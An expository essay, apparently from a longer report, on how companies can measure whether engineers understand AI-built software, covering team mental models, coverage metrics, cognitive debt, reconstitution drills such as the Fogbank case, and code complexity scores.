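An engineer who judged her own understanding perfectly could still speak for only part of a large system. Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988) interviewed people on 17 large projects for *A field study of the software design process for large systems*. One of the main problems they described was a thin spread of application domain knowledge: few staff knew much about the activity the software was for. Johnson quotes their finding in *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems* that many projects had one or two people, usually senior engineers, who took charge of the design. On about a third of the projects, one of these people had remarkable control over the outcome.

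Storey, citing the study, observes that no one developer understands all of a system. She adds that nobody has to, as long as the team shares enough understanding to change the system safely. So the online shop needs to know whether its engineers collectively understand the system, which it can't learn from their average test score.

### Shared mental models and transactive memory

A shared mental model is the overlap in how team members picture their task and each other's roles. Cannon-Bowers and Salas introduced the idea in 1990 to explain how expert teams coordinate while saying very little. If the payments engineer and the warehouse engineer both expect an order to stay on hold until the bank responds, neither has to remind the other.

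Transactive memory is a division of knowledge in which team members specialise and know who knows what. A warehouse engineer doesn't need to understand payment retries if she knows which colleague does. A team can therefore have a good transactive memory even if its members' technical knowledge barely overlaps.

Researchers have several ways to find out how team members picture their work. For relatedness ratings, they list the main concepts in a task and ask each person how closely each pair is related. A program such as Pathfinder turns each person's ratings into a network of the strongest links, and the researchers compare the networks. People can also arrange given concepts or actions into a concept map, or sort them into groups, which is called card sorting. In questionnaires, people agree or disagree with statements about the task. Researchers can also analyse descriptions that people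 give in their own words (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010, *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*).

Suppose two engineers rate five concepts: declined card, retry timer, bank response, order status and parcel dispatch. Each ends up with a network of four links. Both networks link the declined card to the retry timer, the bank response to the order status, and the order status to dispatch. The first engineer also links the retry timer to the bank response, because a late response could lead to a second charge. The second engineer links the declined card to the order status instead. A simple measure of similarity is

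S = links in both networks ÷ links in at least one network,

which here is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

Suppose the first engineer had also missed the link between the timer and the bank response, and had drawn the same network as her colleague. Their similarity would be 1, but both would be wrong about double charges. To measure accuracy, researchers compare each network with an expert's. If the first engineer's original network was correct, both engineers would now score 0.6 for accuracy. Shared errors are a particular risk with AI-built systems, since a whole team can get the same wrong explanation from the same agent. There may also be no expert to supply the correct network.

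### The link with team performance

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 23 studies of how similar team members' mental models were. The table gives the correlations of that similarity with teamwork (such as planning, coordinating and backing each other up) and with performance, corrected for measurement error. A correlation of 0 means no link, and 1 means a perfect link.

| How researchers drew out the mental models | Teamwork | Performance |
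|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Concept maps or card sorting | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Questionnaires | −0.05 | 0.39 |
| All methods | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Questionnaires predicted performance but not teamwork. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus think this is because questionnaires record what people know but not how they think it fits together. Each method's figure comes from only three to nine studies, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against fine-grained comparisons between methods. They also left out studies of accuracy, so their results can't show whether a team that shares a wrong understanding performs worse than one that disagrees.

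*The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) is a larger update covering 128 studies of shared mental models and transactive memory. Overall, team cognition had a correlation of 0.35 with performance, so it accounted for about 12% of the variation in performance. The correlation was 0.39 for shared mental models and 0.29 for transactive memory. An earlier analysis of 65 studies had found a stronger correlation for transactive memory, so the order could change again. Team cognition and performance probably also influence each other, because people who work well together learn how their colleagues think.

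The link is stronger in some teams than in others. A further analysis, *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021), found correlations from 0.22 to 0.42, with teams that depended heavily on outsiders near the top at 0.41. Niler and colleagues argue that team cognition matters most when a team lacks other things to hold it together, such as clear lines of authority. A payments team that relies on a bank and a separate warehouse team may well be in this position.

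Only two of the 23 studies in the 2010 analysis were clearly about teams that build software or information systems. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) cites Faraj and Sproull's 2000 study of software teams for the view that effective teams know where expertise lies, where they need it and how to use it.

In *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 152 software professionals who use AI tools. The more respondents reported using AI with discernment, the more they reported consulting colleagues, and those who consulted colleagues more reported less fragmented knowledge in their teams. This is mild evidence against the worry that people with an AI assistant will consult their colleagues less and so lose track of who knows what. The survey can't show that AI caused the consultation, and it didn't test whether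 respondents really knew who the experts were.

The same weakness affects much of the research on transactive memory. Many studies use a 2003 questionnaire by Kyle Lewis, which records what members believe about their team's specialisation, credibility and coordination. *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues, 2022) combines earlier questionnaires into a similar one for shared mental models. Both questionnaires rely on self-ratings, and a team can misjudge itself as badly as an engineer can.

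### A worked example of coverage

Neither similarity nor accuracy on a few chosen concepts shows whether a team's knowledge extends to the whole system. For that, the shop can measure coverage:

coverage = modules that at least one person understands ÷ all modules.

Suppose two shops each have a team of four engineers running the same six modules. Every engineer takes a comprehension test on every module, and a tick means she passed.

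| Module | Ana | Ben | Carl | Dina | Eva | Finn | Gita | Hugo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Catalogue | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Payments | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – |
| Returns | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| Warehouse | – | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Fraud model | – | – | – | – | ✓ | – | – | – |

Ana, Ben, Carl and Dina are team A, and the others are team B. Each team passed 12 of its 24 tests, so both average 50%. But nobody in team A understands returns, the warehouse or the fraud model. Then Ana leaves team A and Eva leaves team B.

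| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score at first | 50% | 50% |
| Modules somebody understands | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Modules at least two people understand | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Average score after the departure | 50% | 44% |
| Modules somebody still understands | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Team A loses no coverage, because everyone knows the same things. Team B loses payments and the fraud model, which only Eva understood, but it would have lost nothing if Gita had left instead. A manager who watched only the averages would now think team A was ahead, although team B still understands more of the system. The truck factor is an attempt to estimate this kind of dependence on a few people, usually without testing anyone.

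Lucky passes distort coverage more than they distort an average. Suppose nobody in a team of four understands the fraud model, but each person has a 20% chance of passing the test anyway. The chance that at least one of them passes is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, while the chance that two or more pass is only 18%. Requiring two people to pass for each module makes the measure more reliable and gives the team a backup.

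A team could have full coverage of its modules and still not understand how they affect each other. When a late bank response causes the warehouse to send a parcel twice, the fault may lie in how the two modules interact. The shop could add rows to the table for processes that cross modules, such as what happens to an order between a declined card and dispatch.

Team members also need to know who understands each module. The shop could ask everyone whom they would call about each one and check the answers against the test results. If Finn would call Hugo about the fraud model, team B has the knowledge but may not find it in time.

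### Cognitive debt and its warning signs

Storey's March 2026 account of cognitive debt is about how teams lose this shared understanding over time. She describes a student team in her entrepreneurship course that got stuck in week eight, when simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. Storey distinguishes cognitive debt from technical debt, which is in the code, and from intent debt, which is the lack of written goals and reasons.

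She lists five warning signs. The table adds ways a team could count them and other things that could produce the same numbers.

| Warning sign | What a team could count | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to change the system | Requested changes that people put off or refuse | Other work is more urgent |
| Unexpected results | Changes whose effects differ from a prediction written beforehand | An outside service behaves unpredictably |
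| Slow or unpredictable onboarding | Days until a newcomer makes a change and can explain it | The newcomer has little experience |
| Losing track of who knows what | Wrong answers about whom to call | The company has just reorganised |
| Only one or a few people understand the system | Modules that fewer than two people pass a test on | The team is very small |

Storey gives no thresholds for the signs and no data on how well they track understanding. Counting unexpected results looks the most promising, because it tests predictions on real work. Onboarding time may become less useful as agents improve. A newcomer can now have an agent make her first change within a day, so onboarding time should be measured up to the point when she can explain the change herself.

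Software practitioners have proposed many more signs. Tavantzis and colleagues analysed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, published between February 2025 and September 2026. The proposals include:

- the time it takes to recover from a failure, and the share of changes that cause one;
- how often a team reverts code because nobody understood an unusual case;
- the share of a system's rules whose reasons nobody knows;
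- whether people paste error messages into a chat without first forming a guess about the cause;
- a quarterly audit that picks out frequently changed files, checks which ones AI wrote, and tests whether two engineers can explain each.

A company can count failures and reversions from records it already keeps, but these counts measure understanding only indirectly. Recovery takes longer if nobody understands the system, and one practitioner contrasts a ten-minute fix with a four-hour investigation. But if an agent makes the repair, recovery may be quick even if nobody understands the fault. The quarterly audit is a more direct measure, because one person has to explain the code and another has to judge the explanation.

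This review is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but not of which signs work. Tavantzis and colleagues don't report how common each view was, and they call for studies to develop and validate measures of individual and team understanding. The review also isn't independent support for Storey's account, because she is one of its authors and the number of sources peaked in the month after she published a blog post on cognitive debt.

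The questionnaires and network methods from psychology have a moderate, fairly consistent link with team performance, mostly outside software. Neither Storey nor Tavantzis and colleagues report comparing the warning signs of cognitive debt with engineers' test results. A company could do this by testing engineers on a few dozen modules and checking whether fewer people understand the modules with more warning signs.

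### Sampling a whole system

Even with a validated test, measuring a team's understanding of a large system would take a long time. Each person has to rate how related the concepts in every pair are, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of concepts. Five concepts make 10 pairs, and 30 make 435. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus acknowledge that such methods are slow, laborious and hard to use in the field.

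Ordinary comprehension tests can take too long to give to a whole team. If a company has ten engineers and 300 modules, asking everyone ten questions about every module requires 30,000 answers. At one minute per answer, that is 50 hours per engineer, and agents may have rewritten some of the modules before everyone finishes.

One way to spread the burden is to ask very little at a time. An engineer at the software company Mergify used Claude Code, a coding agent, to build a quiz that asks him one question a day about how the company's code behaves. He got three of the first ten right. The questions draw on the code's test suite, so running the code can settle the correct answer even if nobody on the team knows it.

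If all ten engineers answered one question a day, the company would have about 600 answers after a quarter, enough to estimate the average score to within about four percentage points. But there are 3,000 combinations of engineer and module, so at most a fifth of them would have even one answer. The company could concentrate on modules that handle money or change often, plus a few of the others chosen at random, but it would then know little about any particular one of those others.

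A company could also test a team each time it finishes a feature. *We Can Measure How Fast We Ship*, by a software practitioner writing as leonids2005, proposes a "Feature Comprehension Score", for which an AI writes a short test from the development records and team members answer it independently. The questions cover what the feature is for, why the team designed it that way and how to modify it, in line with Naur's theory. This focuses testing on the parts of the system that are changing, but agents increase the number of features to test. The company would also have to repeat the test later to detect forgetting.

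Evidence of a team's understanding might instead come from its ordinary work. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a tool that developers use to write guided paths through a system, connecting users' needs and design decisions to code and tests. An AI compares these paths with recent changes and points out what is missing or out of date. One evening, Storey made more than 20 changes to the tool with AI help and recorded none of them. The next day, the AI's top suggestion was to record a decision that contradicted an existing design record.

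A team could count such gaps without testing anyone. But a complete path shows only that one person could explain the design when writing the path, and that person's colleagues may never have read it. Storey hasn't yet tested whether the paths improve understanding, and she found recording her decisions tedious even with AI help.

Engineers also need a reason to answer honestly. Tavantzis and colleagues advise companies to score teams and keep the results out of individual performance reviews, since people who expect a penalty will hide what they don't know. The shop needs only the number of people who passed each test to calculate coverage, so it could discard their names. But then it couldn't tell in advance that it would lose coverage of payments and the fraud model if Eva left.

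## Can people repair, rebuild or reproduce the system without AI?

If Eva left team B, the shop wouldn't learn whether anyone else understood the fraud model until it next went wrong. A reconstitution drill would show this sooner. In a drill, people restore, repair or rebuild a system without its usual tools or experts, and an organiser records how far they get and how long they take. For an AI-built system, the missing tool is usually the AI that built it. This is the most demanding kind of comprehension test because people have to produce something that works, not just talk sensibly about the system.

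### Fogbank

The US government once went through such a test unintentionally. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began to refurbish a submarine-launched type called the W76 and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by congressional auditors, the agency no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records of the process it used in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had retired or left. A small pilot plant was the only production facility that remained.

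NNSA saw the danger and planned to build a new plant early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider an easier material as a substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late, which left one year instead of two to relearn the process. The agency also temporarily moved the pilot plant's money to other programmes. It shelved the substitute partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Yet in its review of an earlier refurbishment, the agency had warned that past success was often a poor guide to whether it could repeat a process.

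In March 2007, NNSA discovered problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead, due that September, arrived a year late. The extra cost was $69 million, of which $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on the substitute and $24 million on keeping the idle assembly plant ready.

*Irreproducible chemistry results and unknowable secrets* (Chemjobber, 2011) quotes an account of the cause from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Some of the new material was much purer than the old. Purer ingredients usually make a better product, but one impurity had slightly changed the structure of Fogbank, and later stages of production depended on that structure. The impurity came from a chemical in the original raw material. The original makers had set a maximum for it but no minimum, because they did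 not know they needed it. NNSA now adds the chemical separately and controls the amount.

So the people who made Fogbank successfully in the 1980s did not fully understand it either. If tested at the time, they could have described every step but would probably have got the question about impurities wrong. One of Wheeler's signs of understanding is being able to tell which behaviours the rest of a system depends on and which are incidental. Fogbank's makers could not do this for one ingredient, and nobody noticed until that ingredient changed.

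The same could happen with the payment module. Suppose it never charges a customer twice only because the shop's bank ignores repeated requests. The module passes its tests, and the developer can explain each line. A team that rebuilt it for another bank would find the problem, perhaps only after charging some customers twice. A quiz would miss it because nobody would know to ask how the bank handles repeated requests.

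Fogbank is less clear as evidence of how much harm lost knowledge does. GAO mostly blamed poor management, and noted that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay to the programme. NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said it had kept the recipe, but that the retirements had made it harder to build a new production line. Both accounts can be partly right. NNSA could have kept the recipe and still had trouble using it, because the recipe set a maximum but no minimum, and following it more carefully made the product worse.

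### Knowledge that documents leave out

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argued that a country could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons altogether. The two sociologists drew on the history of the weapons and the recollections of designers. They concluded that designers rely on tacit knowledge, which people have but do not put into words, equations or diagrams. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important, though qualified, sense. Rebuilding them would be closer to inventing them again than to copying them. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that even a ban on nuclear tests could cause some of this loss.

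This is close to Naur's claim that a program dies when its team breaks up, but MacKenzie and Spinardi are more cautious. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and "perhaps" nobody can. The missing fact about Fogbank was different, because no one knew it until chemists found it, and they could then write it down in a sentence.

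*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, collects evidence for the argument. The American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War they had only about 50 people at that level. When the government opened a second laboratory in 1952, its designers could read everything the first had written, but their first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing.

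That is close to a reconstruction test with full documentation, but the new designers wanted weapons completely unlike the existing ones and used novel materials, so they might have failed even with more experience. The Soviet Union did try to copy an American bomb, with the help of documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and took four years, slightly longer than the original project. It spent much of that time building a nuclear industry, which documents could not supply.

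Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but the programme will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. This is also a useful way to think about drills. Competent engineers can rebuild almost any module given enough time, so we learn little from whether they eventually succeed and more from how long they take and how often they fail along the way.

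People are also poor at predicting the delay. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos in the 1940s because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

### Drills in software operations and aviation

Many software companies rehearse failures. In a disaster-recovery exercise, engineers pretend to have lost a database or a whole data centre and restore the service from backups, usually in a separate copy of the system. They set two targets beforehand. The recovery time objective is the longest acceptable interruption, and the recovery point objective is the largest acceptable loss of recent data. For example, an online shop might allow two hours of interruption and ten minutes of lost data. If its engineers take three hours to restore the service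 and lose the last five minutes of orders, they miss the first target but meet the second.

In an incident rehearsal, the organiser plants or describes a fault, and the on-call engineers have to deal with it. Google's engineers, for example, act out past failures in a role-playing game called Wheel of Misfortune. Suppose the organiser breaks a copy of the payment module at 10:00. An alarm goes off at 10:06, the engineer finds the cause at 10:50, and payments work again at 11:10. She took 44 minutes after the alarm to diagnose the fault, and the service was down for 70 minutes. The organiser would also count her mistaken steps, such as restarting an unrelated part.

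The time an engineer takes to diagnose a failure measures understanding better than the time she takes to restore service. She can often get a payment system working in five minutes by going back to yesterday's version, and in a real emergency she should, but she can do this without knowing what went wrong. In a fair drill, she can restore the service first and then has to find the cause.

Aviation has the longest experience of checking whether people can still do a job that a machine normally does. Airline pilots are checked regularly in a simulator, where they fly some manoeuvres by hand, such as continuing a take-off after an engine fails. Examiners judge many of these manoeuvres against numerical limits. In the test for the top US pilot's licence, for instance, a pilot in a steep turn must stay within 100 feet of the starting altitude and 10 knots of the starting speed.

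*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft mostly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. The study was small, and flying differs from programming. But if engineers are similar, they could pass a test of writing a loop by hand and still have lost the skills that matter more. A better test would be whether they can tell what state the system is in without the usual display or the agent's summary.

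### A graded drill for the online shop

The shop could start with short exercises and use the longer ones sparingly. The hours in the table are rough guesses for a team of four.

| Exercise | What people do without AI | What the organiser records | What success would show | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a past decision | Say why the module waits a day, and what would change if it waited an hour | Whether records or a trial run support the answer | They know the reasons for the design | 16 |
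| Fix a planted fault | Find out why a copy of the shop charges some customers twice | Time to diagnose, time to repair, wrong fixes | They can find the right place and change it safely | 44 |
| Re-implement a module | Write a replacement from the module's description | Differences when both versions receive the same inputs | They know which behaviours the shop depends on | 56 |
| Reproduce a research result | Retrain the fraud model to check an improvement that an agent reported | Whether the improvement recurs, and whether they predicted the result of a variation | They know what the result depends on | 40 |

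The estimate assumes that each engineer writes one explanation a quarter, which takes half an hour, and that a colleague takes another half hour to check it. Each engineer also spends two hours a quarter on a planted fault, which takes someone three hours to prepare. Once a year, two engineers spend three days rewriting one module, comparing the versions takes another day of work, and one engineer spends a week on the research result. The total is 156 hours a year, a little over 2% of the team's working time if each person works 1,700 hours a year.

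At that rate, the team would need six years to rewrite each of its six modules once. A company with 300 modules would need 16,800 hours to rewrite them all, or about a year's work for its ten engineers. Re-implementation can only be a spot check, so the company should save it for modules where a hidden dependency would do serious harm.

A time means little by itself. If the developer finds a planted fault in 40 minutes, she may know the module well, or the fault may be easy. The shop can compare her with an equally skilled engineer who has never seen the module:

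saving = (newcomer's time − owner's time) ÷ newcomer's time.

If the developer needs 40 minutes and the newcomer needs 100, the developer's knowledge saved 60% of the time. If the newcomer also needs 40, it saved nothing, even though the developer passed. The saving, calculated from the times per fault that Oertel and colleagues reported, was 63% for people's own code and 52% for code they had generated with a model. Engineers differ a lot in speed, so the shop should have each of them work on both a familiar and an unfamiliar module, and average the times over several faults.

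Re-implementation needs a comparison too, because an experienced payments engineer could write a good module without knowing anything about the old one. The shop can run both versions on the same thousand past orders, along with some awkward cases such as a late reply from the bank, and ask the engineers whether they intended each difference. Differences that surprise them are behaviours of the old module that nobody knew about, and one of these could be the shop's equivalent of the impurity. Like any test, the comparison can miss behaviour that its cases don't trigger. If all thousand orders went through the same bank, a dependence on that bank could stay hidden.

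Getting the same number again for the research result mainly shows that the written instructions are complete. Suppose the agent reported that the fraud model raises fewer false alarms when the delivery country is removed from its inputs. An engineer who understands why should be able to predict, before running anything, whether false alarms would also fall if the model were given only the distance to the customer's home.

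### Understanding a proof that Claude found

A mathematical result is harder to test this way because people have to reproduce an argument. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had relied on for years. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network. For a list or network of size *n*, textbook methods take about *n*² and *n*³ steps, and many researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponents. The new algorithms lower them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

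Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm. The two researchers then worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend it. Claude also checked the main results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. That check would establish whether the theorem is true even if no human had followed the argument.

The core of the algorithm is a way to skip work when multiplying two tables of numbers. One table has *N* rows and *D* columns, the other has *D* rows and *N* columns, and *D* is much smaller than *N*. Their product has *N*² entries, but the application needs only a small share of them, at most *N*² ÷ √*D*. Each entry takes about *D* multiplications, so computing the needed ones separately takes about *N*² × √*D* operations. A method that Coppersmith published in 1982 computes the whole product in slightly more than *N*² operations. The new algorithm modifies Coppersmith's method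 to perform only the operations that contribute to the needed entries. If *D* is small enough, this takes about *N*² ÷ *D*^0.063 operations, fewer than it would take to write down the whole product.

Researchers already knew how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into a problem of this kind. They had developed most of these conversions as evidence that the table problem was hard. When it turned out to be easier than they thought, the same conversions produced faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

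The paper contains good evidence that its authors understand what Claude found. They can explain that the idea works here because Coppersmith's method rests on an algebraic identity with unusually convenient gaps, and that it would not work well with most other fast multiplication methods. They had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. They also derived results beyond the original refutation, including a version that answers questions about single entries not specified in advance. In terms of the shop's drill, they could tell the essential part from the incidental ones and modify the design.

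Still, the authors could use Claude and other resources while writing the paper, so it can't show what they could reconstruct alone. A stricter test would have them rebuild the argument on a blackboard some months later. They were also unusually well prepared, because Vassilevska Williams had helped develop several of the conversions. The case shows that leading specialists can come to understand an AI's proof in their own field, but not whether a typical researcher could, or whether specialists could keep up if such proofs arrived every week.

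Understanding the idea behind the program is more useful here than having the program, because other researchers can use the idea. Even on a list of a billion numbers, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 reduces the number of steps by less than 2%, before counting the new method's overheads.

### Should engineers have to work without AI?

An engineer at the shop could reasonably object to being tested without AI. Nobody tests whether she can program without a compiler. Early programmers wrote machine instructions by hand. Most programmers today could not, and software is no worse for it. Dennis describes a similar change in biology. Copying DNA in the laboratory once took a technician with "golden hands", but now anyone trained to use the right machine can do it. If AI agents will always be available, a test without them measures a skill that is going out of use. It may also fail someone who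 understands the system's design well but has forgotten how to write a database query.

The comparison with compilers is incomplete, because a programmer who uses a compiler still decides what the program should do, in a text she can read and change, and the compiler follows the published rules of the language. The developer who asked for a payment module left most of the decisions to the agent, including the one-day wait. A programmer can also ignore a compiler's mistakes because they are so rare, but she can't yet ignore an agent's. When the agent's code fails, the agent may again overlook the fault it missed the first time.

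Different worries call for different tests. If the worry is that the AI will be unavailable, because of a network failure or because the shop has stopped trusting it, people should practise what they would have to do without it, such as stopping payments, restoring the last good version and working out whom the shop charged twice. Airlines similarly require pilots to show that they can land without the autopilot, but not that they can navigate by the stars. By this standard, rewriting a whole module by hand is hard to justify as preparation for an emergency, although it is a good way to find hidden dependencies.

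If the worry is that the AI will be wrong, taking it away makes the test less realistic. The organiser could instead give the engineer an agent set up to suggest a plausible but false cause for the planted fault. An engineer who understands the module should notice that the suggestion is wrong, while one who doesn't may apply the fix, see the alarm stop and assume the fault is fixed.

It is not yet clear how much a test without AI would reveal that a quiz would not. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, students who had used an agent knew their code less well than the others but extended it about as successfully without the agent, perhaps because they started from better programs. Wheeler predicts that teams that understand their systems poorly will fail to resolve incidents even when their authorship records look good. Drills would be a safe way to test that prediction without waiting for a real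 failure.

Testing whether people can repair, rebuild or reproduce a system without AI would require willing participants. In METR's 2026 follow-up to its trial of AI and programming speed, 57 developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly chose which ones the developers had to do without AI. A growing share of the developers they approached did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

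METR's findings on developers who refused to work without AI are narrower than The Next Web's conclusion from those refusals, that dependence on the tools has outpaced the evidence for them. The refusals seem to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Refusing to work without AI also doesn't show that a developer is unable to. The developer who expected to need 20 hours evidently believed that the task was possible, but disliked the waste of time.

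The effect on a drill's results would be much the same, though. If the shop asked for volunteers, it would mostly hear from engineers who were comfortable without AI, and they would choose modules they knew, so the scores would look best when dependence on AI was greatest. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and tasks that participants can't choose. The shop has an advantage over METR because it can hold drills in working hours and draw the names and modules at random. It should still record who asks to be excused and from which module, because several requests to avoid the fraud model would be a reason to test it first.

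## Can software score how understandable code is?

An understandability score is a number that software computes from code alone, meant to predict how easily people will understand it. A drill takes engineers hours, but software can score every module a company owns in minutes and do so again after each change. Many companies already have these scores because common code-checking tools report them.

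### Counting branches and nesting

One of the oldest scores is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It counts the points where a program can take more than one path. For a single function, the usual formula is

M = number of decisions + 1.

A function with no branches scores 1, and each condition or loop adds another 1. Critics objected that the count is the same whether the conditions follow one another or sit inside one another, although nested conditions seem harder to follow. In 2017, SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, introduced cognitive complexity to deal with this. It has three rules:

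- Add nothing for constructs that only shorten the code, such as giving a group of statements a name so that other code can call it.
- Add 1 for each break in the straight-line flow, such as a loop, a condition or a function that calls itself.
- Add another 1 for each level of nesting around such a break.

*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* compares the two scores on two short methods. The first loops through a list of numbers, and a condition inside the loop keeps the primes. The second imitates a slot machine. It draws a random number below 1,000, and a `switch` statement chooses what to do for 777, for 123 and for anything else.

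| Score | Prime numbers | Slot machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 1 for the loop + 1 for the condition = 2 | 1 for each of three branches = 3 |
| Cognitive complexity | 1 for the loop + 2 for the nested condition = 3 | 1 for the whole `switch` = 1 |

In the example, cyclomatic complexity ranks the slot-machine method as harder, while cognitive complexity ranks the prime-number method as harder. The second ranking seems more sensible, because a reader can go down the `switch` like a list but has to keep the loop in mind while reading the condition. The example's cyclomatic counts are slightly unusual because they treat "anything else" as a separate branch and leave out the 1 that the usual formula adds to the number of decisions. Each method contains two decisions, so the usual formula gives both the same score of 3.

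Both scores also leave out things that could confuse a reader. Java programmers normally end each case of a `switch` with the command `break`. If someone forgets it after the case for 777, the program goes on to run the code for 123 as well. The missing `break` is easy to overlook, and it changes neither score.

### Learning from people's ratings

Buse and Weimer based their readability model on people's opinions instead of fixed rules. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model works. About 120 people, mostly computer science students, rated 100 Java snippets from 1 (unreadable) to 5 (readable). Each snippet contained three simple statements and their context, such as comments. The snippets' average ratings fell into two clusters, so Buse and Weimer labelled one cluster readable and the other unreadable. They then measured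 features of each snippet, such as line length and the number of names, and trained a classifier to predict the label from these features, so that it could label code nobody had rated.

Posnett and colleagues got better results on the same snippets with only three measurements: the number of lines, the variety of symbols and Halstead volume. The last of these is

V = *N* × log₂ *n*,

where *N* is the number of operators and operands in the code, and *n* is how many different ones there are. A snippet with 20 of them, eight of them distinct, has a volume of 20 × 3 = 60. Dorn extended the approach to Python and to CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips, with ratings from more than 5,000 people. Scalabrino and colleagues added features of the words in names and comments.

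All these models predict whether people will find code readable, not whether they will understand it. They can also be badly wrong about readability. *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) gives the example of a very compact program that calculates the day of the week using a table of month offsets hidden in a string. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible score, but four established models rated it more readable than at least about three quarters of the 1,100 samples in the comparison.

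### Do the scores track understanding?

Scalabrino and colleagues also tested whether existing measurements reflect understanding. They collected 444 assessments of open-source code from 63 professional developers, according to *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026). They compared these assessments with 121 measurements, including line counts, cyclomatic complexity, the readability of comments and the developers' own experience.

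None of the 121 measurements captured understandability. Only one correlated even weakly with the time developers took, at 0.11, which would account for about 1% of the variation. The strongest correlation with developers' ratings was −0.13. Combinations of measurements did better, but still not well. Trockman and colleagues reanalysed the data with different statistical methods and found a small but significant link between features of the code and understandability. They thought a useful score might be possible with more data.

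Cognitive complexity was not among the 121. To test it, *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* pooled ten experiments with 427 snippets and about 24,000 evaluations. If the score works, people should take longer on snippets with higher scores, answer fewer questions about them correctly and rate them lower.

| Compared with | Experiments | Range of correlations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
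| Time taken | 9 | −0.03 to 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Correct answers | 6 | −0.52 to 0.57 | −0.13 |
| Ratings of how easy the code is | 4 | −0.57 to −0.04 | −0.29 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | −0.10 to 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Brain activity | 1 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.00 |

The link with time is by far the strongest, but it isn't directly comparable with the 0.11 above, which comes from a single experiment. The analysis also averaged all readers' results for each snippet, so its figures, like those in Arvan and colleagues' study, don't show which readers will struggle.

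The results for correct answers were mixed, perhaps because people spend longer on difficult code until they get it right. Participants in an experiment can usually take that time, but a developer with dozens of agent-written changes to review may not have it, so complicated code could lead to more misunderstanding at work than in the laboratory.

Another problem is that code with more branches is usually longer, and longer code takes longer to read whatever its structure. The pooled correlations don't separate the effect of branching from the effect of length. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving AI-written code, cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions. In that comparison, complexity scores carried little information once the researchers had controlled for size.

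Cognitive complexity also does not account for the names in code. Developers in Hofmeister and colleagues' experiment found faults faster when names were words, but an agent could rename every variable in the payment module to a random letter without changing the module's score.

### Ratings that contradict each other

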